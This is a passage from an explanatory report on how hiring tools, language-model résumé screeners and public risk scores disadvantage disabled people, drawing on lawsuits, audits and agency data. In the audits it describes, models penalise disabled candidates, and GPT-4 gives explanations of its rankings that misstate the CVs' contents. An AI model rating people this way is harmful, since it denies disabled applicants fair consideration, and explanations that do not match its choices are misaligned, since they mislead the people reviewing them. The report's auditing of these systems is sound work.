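Jones's lawyers apply the four-fifths rule to the groups' average scores, but the rule compares selection rates, which depend on the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer sets the pass mark at the higher group's average, it selects 50% of that group and 31% of the other, a ratio of 0.62, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold. If the pass mark is one standard deviation lower, it selects 84% and 69%, and the ratio of 0.82 passes. Nobody can do this calculation for the people in Jones's disability claim. He alleges that Aon never studied whether the tests disadvantage people with autism, PTSD,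 anxiety, depression or OCD.

The newest complaint came on 6 October 2026, when the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a test called Emotify. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. Criteria markets the result as a measure of emotional intelligence, including the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may therefore exclude qualified autistic people. Emotify does resemble a well-known research test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which asks people to choose the word that best describes a photograph of someone's eyes. Autistic adults have tended to score lower on that test.

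The ACLU also argues that giving Emotify before a job offer probably amounts to a banned medical inquiry. The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, a 2005 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Rent-A-Center had used a psychiatric questionnaire, the MMPI, to choose people for promotion. The company said it was interested only in personality, but the court ruled that the questionnaire was a medical examination because it was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness. Emotify is a harder case because Criteria sells it as a hiring test, not a diagnostic one. If resemblance to a diagnostic test is enough to make a test medical, many commercial personality tests could be unlawful before a job offer, but otherwise a vendor could sell employers the content of a diagnostic test under another name.

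### Do these tests predict who will do the job well?

Vendors have a serious argument that an ordinary job interview is a poor test and gives interviewers plenty of opportunity to reject someone for avoiding eye contact, whereas a standard assessment asks everyone the same questions and scores them by the same rules. In a 2022 reanalysis of hiring research, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews correlate with job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Their estimates were 0.31 for cognitive tests and 0.19 for tests of conscientiousness.

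Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that a test accounts for:

0.42² = 0.18 and 0.19² = 0.04

So even a good structured interview leaves most of the difference between workers unexplained. The figure also comes largely from interviews scored by people, so it doesn't show that software scores them equally well.

The evidence for emotional intelligence tests depends on the job. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman found that higher scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence predicted better performance in jobs with high emotional demands, such as dealing with upset customers, but worse performance in jobs with low emotional demands. An employer might therefore be able to justify giving such a test to crisis-line workers, but using it to choose accountants would be hard to justify.

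A test that predicts performance across all workers may also fail to do so for a small group of them. Suppose a test of reading facial expressions predicts performance among non-autistic salespeople because those who read faces well notice when a customer is losing interest. An autistic salesperson might get the same information by asking. The test would then underrate her, but with two or three autistic people in a sample of several hundred, the overall correlation would barely change. To detect the problem, a vendor would have to recruit enough autistic workers and compare their scores with their job performance.

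### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 after employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. His disability claim relies partly on personality and cognitive tests he took for some applications. He says these tests were likely to reveal mental health conditions.

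The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of the case against Workday go ahead. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. Lin relied on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application.

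A rejection in the middle of the night is good evidence that a computer sent it, but weaker evidence of why the applicant was rejected. An employer might have told the software to reject anyone without a particular licence. Lin did not have to decide at that stage which explanation was right. Workday denies the allegations and told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) that customers can enable, disable, use or ignore the features of its recruiting software, including AI features.

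The table lists the main rulings since then. It also draws on reports by HR Dive and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

| Date | Ruling | Effect on the disability claims |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim | None |
| March 2026 | Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants | She dismissed a second plaintiff's disability claim but let her amend it |
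| May 2026 | A magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data | They must find other evidence |
| June 2026 | Lin let claims under California law proceed | She let the second plaintiff's amended claim proceed |
| July 2026 | Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age ruling | None |

The second plaintiff, Jill Hughes, bases her disability claim on asthma and having survived cancer, according to HR Dive. Her amended complaint alleges that hiring software can detect "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" and use these as proxies for disability to reject people (June ruling, quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday objected that Hughes had introduced a new theory without permission. Lin disagreed, but did not decide whether Workday's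 software works this way.

In the same ruling, Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment law for screening it ran from its headquarters there, even when the applicant lived in another state. That may affect other software vendors in California. The California claims in this case concern sex, race and age, but the reasoning could help a disabled applicant who sued later.

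The May ruling on bias testing shows how hard these claims are to prove. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. A reasonable argument for this rule is that companies might test less if they had to hand the results to opponents. But it also means a company can know much more about its software's errors than the people suing over them.

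### Meta's layoffs and workers on leave

Workplace software raises a similar problem for people who already have jobs. Carlton Fields reported that 26 Meta employees sued the company on 13 July 2026 over a round of about 8,000 layoffs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Each had taken protected medical or family leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. They allege that Meta used several AI systems to help choose whom to lay off, including one that produced a productivity score from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. They also allege that Meta tracked how much each employee used AI tools.

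According to the lawsuit, as quoted by Fortune (2026), many of these scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is on protected leave or whose disability reduces their output. This could happen, for example, if two employees each complete 10 tasks a week, but one works 50 weeks in the year and completes 500 tasks, while the other works 34 weeks, spends 16 on medical leave and completes 340.

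total = tasks per week × weeks worked

The totals are 500 and 340, so a ranking by total puts the second employee 32% behind a colleague who works at the same rate. Dividing by weeks worked would fix that, but it would not help someone whose disability slows their work or who has an agreed lighter schedule, because their weekly rate is lower too. The plaintiffs say the law required Meta to review such cases individually and that Meta did not.

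Meta says that people made all the layoff decisions and denies using employees' AI usage to choose whom to lay off. Judge William Orrick refused to block the layoffs while the case continued. He found "serious questions" about the merits but not enough proof of irreparable harm, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He also said that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and that he had to accept Meta's account because there was no evidence to rebut it, according to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026).

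At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said he would probably refuse a longer-lasting order as well. The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, and he thought the claims probably belonged there. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the employees could ask an arbitrator for an independent audit of the layoffs. But arbitration is confidential, so an audit that found discrimination might never become public. Many of the plaintiffs took parental leave, so the case is only partly about disability.

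No court has yet decided whether Workday's software rejected anyone because of a disability, whether Meta's scores affected its choice of whom to lay off, or whether ADEPT-15 or Emotify is a medical examination. The rulings so far have mostly been about who may sue whom and what evidence they can demand.

### Enforcement in the United States and the EU

US workers increasingly have to bring these cases themselves. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, ordering federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact and the EEOC to review its pending cases that rely on disparate impact. The EEOC's enforcement plan still lists technology in hiring as a priority, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) concludes that the order makes it difficult for the agency to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally, which is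 the usual allegation against screening software.

The order can't repeal the ADA, and private plaintiffs such as Jones can still sue once the EEOC gives them notice. Claims about medical questions before a job offer or missing accommodations don't rely on disparate impact, so the order doesn't directly affect them.

The EEOC still investigates employment tests. In May 2026 the agency announced that it had asked a federal court to enforce two subpoenas against Psychological Dimensions, a company that assesses job applicants for a Colorado county and its sheriff's office (EEOC, 2026). The agency wanted to obtain screening questions about applicants' past discrimination complaints and legal proceedings. According to Pryor and Alfheim in *When Pre-Employment Assessments Trigger EEOC Scrutiny*, the court refused in June because the original complaint concerned a psychological interview after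 a job offer. The EEOC appealed in September.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. One concern in the Act's preamble is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The same concern applies to autistic people, and to people whose faces move little because of paralysis or Parkinson's disease.

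The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it doesn't cover software that rates interview transcripts. It probably doesn't cover Emotify either, because Emotify scores how well applicants read other people's emotions and doesn't infer their own. An employer in Berlin may not use software to judge from an applicant's voice whether she is anxious, but the ban would not stop it from asking her to name the emotion in a photograph. If that question excluded her because she is autistic, she would have to rely on disability discrimination law.

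## How do language models rate job candidates who disclose a disability?

A controlled audit can test whether a language model penalises disabled applicants more directly than a lawsuit can. Social scientists have long audited human employers this way, using pairs of applications that differ in one detail. In the best-known audit, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

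*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested language models by altering details that signal an invented applicant's race and gender, to separate bias from differences in qualifications. It also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to confirm that they could identify them from the altered details. A name doesn't reveal a disability, so auditors have instead used awards on a CV, answers on an application form and plain statements of disability. The results depend partly on which of these they chose.

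### An award that lowered the ranking

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, used the real CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made an enhanced version by adding four items that referred to disability: being a finalist for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. They asked GPT-4 to rank the plain and enhanced CVs for a student research job at a large software company. The student had already passed a recruiter's screening for that job.

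The team made six enhanced versions of the CV, one for disability in general and five for particular conditions, and ran each comparison ten times. Each enhanced CV contained everything in the plain one and more, so it should have ranked higher every time. The table shows how often each one did.

| Disability mentioned | Wins out of 10, ordinary GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, GPT-4 told to avoid ableism |
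|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

If GPT-4 had chosen between the CVs at random, the enhanced CVs would have won about 30 times. The autism CV lost ten times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). GPT-4 was also unreliable when comparing two identical CVs, picking a winner three times out of ten instead of declaring a tie. The results for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy were still significantly worse than that error rate would explain.

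GPT-4's explanations were sometimes wrong. One described the autism CV as showing "less emphasis on leadership roles", although it included an additional leadership award. Another described the cerebral palsy CV as having a narrow research focus, although both CVs listed the same research. A model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice, but these explanations suggest that GPT-4 may have penalised an apparent interest in diversity work as well as disability itself. In the team's checks, adding awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's ranking, so extra length alone does not explain the lower rankings.

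Glazko and colleagues tried to reduce the bias using OpenAI's tool for customising GPT-4, which requires no programming. They told it to avoid ableist bias and apply principles of disability justice. Wins rose from 15 to 37, but when each disability was tested separately, the improvement was statistically significant only for deafness and for disability in general. Results for depression did not improve. An employer who tested the fix with only the word "disability" would have seen ten wins out of ten and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

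The study used one CV, one job and one old model, so its percentages don't apply to current products. But it shows why a disabled applicant might leave an achievement off their CV.

### "I do not want to answer"

Many employers ask applicants whether they have a disability, often on a form separate from the CV, to support diversity programmes. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested what happens if a language model is given the answer. They gave five small models three profiles with the same name, gender and race. One candidate reported a past or present disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. They told each model that all three had similar qualifications, education and experience, and asked it to pick one.

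The researchers repeated this about 102,000 times across 16 occupations and three versions of the prompt, with the profiles in random order. They chose occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. All five models most often picked the candidate who reported no disability.

Llama 3.2 and Mistral picked candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability more often than those who disclosed one, but GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. To choose the safer of these two options, a disabled applicant would therefore need to know which model the employer used. In one explanation, Mistral treated the answer "no" as meaning that the candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations".

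This design is good at detecting a preference but doesn't reliably show how strong it is. Because the three candidates are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide almost every case. Real applicants differ in many ways that could outweigh it.

### The largest audit: 29 models and 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used public labour statistics to invent 100 different candidates for each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They then made eight copies of each CV, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or non-disabled. Each copy included a block of text stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

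Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. To separate the effect of disability from the effect of a better degree, the researchers fitted an equation to the choices:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (D_A − D_B) + terms for gender, race, qualifications and order

D is 1 for a candidate who reports a disability and 0 for one who does not. If only A is disabled and the two are otherwise equal, everything except β drops out. β is therefore the log of the ratio between how often the model picks the disabled candidate and how often it picks the other. A negative β is a penalty. For the 20 models that had gone through post-training, the stage that adapts a model to instructions and human preferences, the pooled results were:

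disabled: e^(−0.066) = 0.94, or 6% less often

female: e^(0.119) = 1.13, or 13% more often

Black: e^(0.079) = 1.08, or 8% more often

These models would choose a disabled candidate over an otherwise equal non-disabled one about 483 times in 1,000. Being disabled lowered a candidate's chances about as much as having six months less education.

Some post-trained models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, although every one favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates. An employer therefore can't infer from the 6% average how its own software rates disabled candidates.

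The penalty also varied by occupation and work experience. The fitted equation implies a penalty of about 4% in the occupations where disabled workers are rarest and about 9% where they are most common. The penalty was about 11% for candidates with no work experience, who may include people whose disability delayed their first job, and 7% for the rest.

### What post-training changed

To find out where the penalty came from, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a model before and after post-training, with the same underlying architecture. A difference within a pair should therefore come from post-training, although the comparison can't show which part of it was responsible.

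| Effect on the log odds of selection | Before | After | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |

In ordinary percentages, the disability penalty in these pairs grew from about 3% to about 8%. (The 6% above is the average for all 20 post-trained models.)

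The last row of the table shows that post-training made disability matter less relative to education. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and barely used the qualifications. Afterwards, nearly everything on the CV affected their choices much more. The weight on education grew faster than the weight on disability, so the disability penalty fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 years of education to about 0.9. Disabled applicants are still worse off after post-training, because the penalty to their chance of selection grew, and that chance is what matters to them. The advantages for women and Black candidates, by contrast, grew slightly faster than the weight on education.

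The researchers looked for a reason for this difference in the public training data of the Olmo-3 model family. They examined 110,295 examples about safety, roughly 5% of those in the post-training dataset. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

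They also changed one candidate's label from non-disabled to disabled and measured, at each layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate before and after post-training. At the final layer, post-training changed this push by +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates. Averaged over all layers, the change for disability was slightly positive, but still the smallest of the three.

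These measurements show where the difference appears in the model, but not that the training data caused it. A direct test would be to add more examples about disability equality to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the audit, which the study did not do.

### Are human employers worse?

In field experiments, human employers have shown much more bias against disabled applicants than the models did. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite a review of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than equally qualified applicants. One US experiment found a gap of 26%, which is still more than four times the models' 6%.

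The two kinds of study measure different things because a real employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. Suppose an employer decides on each application independently and calls back 10% of non-disabled applicants and 5.9% of disabled ones, a 41% gap. It would then call back only the non-disabled member of a pair in 9.4% of cases (0.10 × 0.941) and only the disabled member in 5.3% (0.059 × 0.90). When exactly one applicant got a call, it would be the disabled applicant 36% of the time, whereas the models chose the disabled applicant 48% of the time. The forced choice therefore explains little of the difference between employers and models.

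How candidates disclose a disability may explain more. In the invented CVs, candidates reported only that they had a disability, whereas applicants in the US experiment disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome. GPT-4 had treated autism far worse than disability in general, so a model that penalises the general word by 6% might penalise depression or autism by much more.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of 18 models, acknowledges that its machine-written résumés only approximate the variety of those written by people. It also found that models could infer gender from hobbies and ethnicity from languages even after the researchers had removed names. Real CVs may reveal a disability indirectly too, for example through a special school or a gap in employment, and an audit that states the disability outright does not test how models respond to those clues. An, Acquaye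 and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, found that the ranking of racial and gender groups changed with the wording of the prompt template.

The comparison still gives employers a reason to consider software. A recruiter with 300 applications faces a complex decision, and Macquarie University's *From bias to balance* describes research, including an experiment with 238 human resources professionals, in which people relied more on stereotypes about disability as hiring decisions became more complex.

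Many employers would use a model to make a shortlist and then have people choose from it, so a disabled applicant could be penalised by both the model and the interviewers. If the model shortlists disabled applicants at 0.94 times the usual rate and interviewers then favour them at 0.59 times the usual rate, the combined ratio is 0.94 × 0.59, or about 0.55. In this example, adding the model would make the outcome slightly worse than the 0.59 from interviewers alone. The model would help only if it replaced a biased human decision or changed how people made theirs.

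### What models write about disabled candidates

Many tools also summarise candidates in words, so selection rates don't capture everything a recruiter sees. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of language by asking six models to imagine two hiring managers discussing a candidate for a job as a teacher or a software developer. Every candidate was 35 and had five years of relevant experience. The profiles varied by disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste, which gave 2,820 conversations.

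The team checked the conversations for eight harms, defined with help from four experts who had experience of disability. Five are specific to disability, including infantilisation (treating the candidate as less capable or independent) and anticipated ableism (worrying about what parents or clients will think). The other three, which can affect any marginalised group, are tokenism, treating someone as an inspiration because of their identity, and "superhumanization" (crediting someone with extraordinary abilities because of their identity). Researchers labelled 165 conversations, and GPT-5 labelled the rest after performing well when compared with the human labels.

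At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about candidates without a disability. The second figure was partly due to imaginary managers remarking that a candidate without a disability would save the company the cost of accommodations. Autistic candidates received the most exaggerated praise. In one conversation, a manager hoped for "someone who writes bug-free code".

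The toxicity classifier Perspective gave none of these conversations a score above 0.3, probably because the remarks were polite.

The 99.7% figure partly reflects the study's design. The managers had to discuss each candidate in detail, but the prompt gave them little to discuss besides the candidate's identity. The definitions of harm are also broad. A remark that someone could be just as productive with the right tools counts as a harm because it presents technology as a way to overcome the disability, though some disabled applicants might see it as a fair point in their favour. The comparisons between groups are more informative than the total because the same prompt and definitions applied to every profile.

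### Do the effects of disability, gender and caste compound?

The table compares disabled candidates whose profiles gave no gender or caste with disabled candidates who were also marginalised by gender (women and transgender people), caste (Dalits), or both. The caste system historically confined Dalits to stigmatised occupations.

| Change in how often the harm appeared | Gender added | Caste added | Both added |
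|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenism | +24% | +42% | +51% |
| Inspiration | +4% | −3% | +51% |
| Superhumanization | +8% | +20% | +10% |
| Infantilisation | −3% | +5% | 0% |
| Anticipated ableism | +1% | +4% | −8% |

Phutane and colleagues conclude that harms compound across identities, meaning that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures support this for inspiration, which barely changed when they added gender or caste alone to a profile but rose by half when they added both. Tokenism rose with each identity, but adding both raised it by less than the sum of the separate increases. The disability-specific harms were already so common that they had little room to rise. The caste profiles also placed the job in India, so some of the change may come from the country.

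Wang, Shen and Thaler found no such compounding in selection. They added terms to their equation for candidates who were both disabled and female, or both disabled and Black, and neither term differed significantly from zero. The effects simply add up on the log scale:

disabled woman compared with a non-disabled man: 0.119 − 0.066 = 0.053, and e^0.053 = 1.05

The models would therefore choose a disabled woman about 5% more often than an equally qualified non-disabled man of the same race, but 6% less often than an equally qualified non-disabled woman. Given the precision of the estimates, an extra penalty of more than about 4% for either combination is unlikely.

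Both findings can be true because one is about who gets chosen and the other about what the model writes. In a generated conversation, a manager may say that hiring a disabled Dalit woman would improve the company's diversity figures. That counts as tokenism, but it is also an argument for hiring her. She could get the job and still have colleagues who think she was hired to fill a quota.

The studies also covered different identities. The selection study did not include caste or transgender candidates, so it can't rule out compounding for them. Compounding could also occur in particular models without showing in the study's average. When Kamruzzaman and Kim added a disability to candidates of different races, Gemma switched from favouring Hispanic candidates to favouring White ones, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral favoured Black candidates more strongly.

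Phutane and colleagues asked each model to end with the candidate's probability of success. They could have used these probabilities to test the link between the models' words and decisions, but they analyzed the harmful language and not the probabilities.

### Queer and neurodivergent candidates

Few audits cover queer candidates. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) included non-binary candidates, but it comes from a 2024 thesis and uses models from that time. The researchers put 25 gender-neutral names on 120 real, anonymised résumés and followed each name with "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". The models generally rated the "they/them" candidates as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them compared with men. LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral offered them lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2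 13B offered them higher pay. The researchers suggest that the models may not have interpreted "they/them" correctly on a résumé.

All the transgender candidates in the *ABLEIST* study were also disabled. The models' descriptions of them contained more tokenism than descriptions of disabled men, but the study can't show how the models would describe a transgender candidate without a disability. None of these audits tested gay, lesbian or bisexual candidates, although doing so would be simple. Researchers have already audited human employers this way, using résumés that mentioned queer organisations.

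Most large audits still treat gender as male or female. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that ten favoured women. It had no non-binary category, and neither did the Gender Shades audit of face software.

The evidence on neurodivergent people is mostly about autism, and the evidence on how autistic candidates fare in selection comes mainly from the ten GPT-4 comparisons from 2024. None of these audits reports separate results for ADHD or dyslexia. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used data on 400,000 people to examine an interactive assessment, an older kind of hiring software. It compared candidates who had used accommodations for ADHD, dyslexia or colour blindness with those who had not, and reported that the developers' bias-reduction methods worked. That result can't be applied to language models that read CVs, but it shows that a company with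 enough applicants can check how its software treats neurodivergent people, at least those who ask for accommodations.

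## What happens when benefit, child-welfare and exam systems treat disability as a warning sign?

Employers may use software scores to choose which applicants to interview. Public agencies use scores in much the same way, to pick out a few cases from many, but a high score at a benefits office may lead to an investigation.

To build a risk score, an agency takes old cases whose outcomes it knows, such as claims its inspectors have already checked. It then fits an equation that links those outcomes to what was on file beforehand. A common choice is logistic regression, the method Ungless and colleagues used on their TikTok survey:

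ln(odds of the outcome) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x represents a fact on file, for example 1 if a household receives a certain benefit and 0 if it doesn't. The odds ratio for that fact is e^b. Odds ratios multiply, so two facts with ratios of 2 and 3 together raise the odds sixfold.

A model can factor in disability directly, if its inputs include a disability benefit or a diagnosis, or indirectly, through a proxy. For example, someone whose illness comes and goes may work irregular hours, and a model that treats irregular income as risky will give her a higher risk score even if it has no record of her illness.

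Benefit rules get complicated when someone combines a disability allowance with part-time wages, so honest people in that position probably make more mistakes on their forms. A model trained to find mistakes could do so accurately and still send inspectors to people who have not been dishonest.

### The French family-benefits score

France's national family allowance fund, CNAF, pays housing, family, minimum-income and disability benefits. Every month it analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring.

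The model CNAF used until the end of 2025 included disability as a direct input for some people. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament complained that receiving the adult disability allowance while working raised a claimant's score, citing analyses by La Quadrature du Net, Le Monde and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code. A court filing, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), lists the inputs that raise the new score, and the adult disability allowance is not among them. The model uses one equation for months when CNAF's system pre-filled a household's income and another for months when it did not. The table gives some of the odds ratios.

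| Fact on file | Without pre-filled income | With pre-filled income |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits averaging €200–1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits averaging over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit averaging over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Several of these could act as proxies for disability. A disabled person with a part-time job can receive both the in-work benefit and the disability allowance. With the ratios in the first column, her odds would be 2.7 × 1.5 = 4.05 times those of an otherwise identical person with neither benefit on file. If that other person's risk were 2%, hers would be 7.6%.

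There is some evidence of such an effect. In October 2025, CNAF's own statisticians compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all claimants. Families who receive an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented in the high-scoring group, as were single mothers, people on low incomes and households with members from outside the EU. The filing doesn't give the size of the gap for families with a disabled child, and it presents that gap as discrimination against poor people, not disabled people. La Quadrature du Net's public statement that "disability benefits" raise the score therefore fits the old model better than the new one.

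CNAF told the court that it needs these facts to calculate benefits and that its statisticians' study was not reliable or significant. It accepts that the score affects low-income households more than better-off ones, but argues that random checks would put a different pressure on other groups. The claimants answer that using a fact to calculate someone's benefits is different from using it to decide whom to check. They are right about the difference, but an agency that must find errors has a legitimate reason to look where errors are common. It is harder to say whether the extra errors it finds justify repeated checks on the same kinds of families.

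Fifteen organisations, including the disability association APF France handicap, brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more joined in January 2026. The coalition says in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (Syndicat des avocats de France, 2026) that France's rights ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in observations sent to the court in October 2025. The ombudsman's opinion carries weight but does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when the claimants filed their own observations on 30 January 2026.

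### The UK's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the head of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), cites an official estimate of about 100,000 fraudulent requests for advances in one 18-month period before 2020.

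DWP now scores new requests with a classifier trained on the outcomes of past ones. Staff review the requests it rates high risk and approve or refuse them. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's entry in a public register, DWP describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics" and withholds most other details.

A February 2024 internal analysis of DWP's AI fraud detection system found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP redacted so much of the analysis that readers couldn't tell whether the model flagged disabled people more often or less often. Public Law Project, the legal charity that obtained the document, wrote in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* that the system had discriminated against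 people with disabilities, but the redacted version could not support that claim.

A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), suggests the opposite. In the year to March 2025, the model flagged claimants who had reported an illness 37% as often as those who hadn't. Staff then refused flagged requests from claimants who had reported an illness 55% as often as other flagged requests. DWP counts a refusal as a correct flag, although a refusal does not prove fraud.

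DWP called this a "good" outcome because both numbers are below one. But the second number means that a flag on an ill claimant was more likely to be wrong. To see which effect matters more, let p be the share of flags that staff upheld for claimants without an illness. The rate of wrong flags among all ill claimants, relative to everyone else, is then

0.37 × (1 − 0.55p) ÷ (1 − p)

If p were 20%, ill claimants would face 0.41 times the usual risk of a wrong flag. They would face a higher risk than others only if p were above 79%. On these figures, the model probably leaves most ill claimants unflagged, but its low success rate among those it flags suggests it could safely flag fewer.

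Reported illness is also a poor stand-in for disability because the form asks about "any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions", which could include a temporary illness. DWP has a separate, optional equality questionnaire but uses the answers only when at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the flagged claimants did. The design of a form can also make records inaccurate. Wang and colleagues quote someone with depression and anxiety whose online form had no option for either and would not let them continue unless they said they had no disability.

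Age complicates the result because disability is more common at older ages, and the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44. Staff upheld flags on the older group only 58% as often. DWP did not test whether the age and illness effects multiply, but if they do, an ill 60-year-old would be about as likely to be flagged as a healthy 40-year-old (2.8 × 0.37 = 1.04).

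DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It reports that flagged requests that staff approve are delayed by a median of one day, and that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. The direct savings are small. Schofield put them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

DWP may soon use scores on existing claims too. In October 2026 an MP asked how often it had used AI or machine learning to refer claims for investigation, and for the rates by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported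 that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true only because a review is not formally a fraud investigation.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff who answer the child-neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The score, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Removal is the authorities' decision, and an imperfect guide to whether a parent will harm a child. If caseworkers have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents, the tool's scores can reproduce that bias.

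The tool's inputs have included records of mental health treatment and disability. Sally Ho and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in 2023 that the county acknowledged using data tied to the disabilities of children, parents and other household members because it helped predict whether a child would be removed from home. The county said it had updated the tool several times and sometimes dropped such data. Ho and Burke also reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints that it could discriminate against disabled people.

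The records come mostly from public services, so a mother who sees a county psychiatrist appears in them and a mother with a private therapist does not. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks described this problem in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Researchers at the ACLU added in 2023 that some inputs record whether a person has ever used a service, so a family can never clear them. Together, these problems give parents a reason to avoid help they need.

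### Formulas that cut home-care hours

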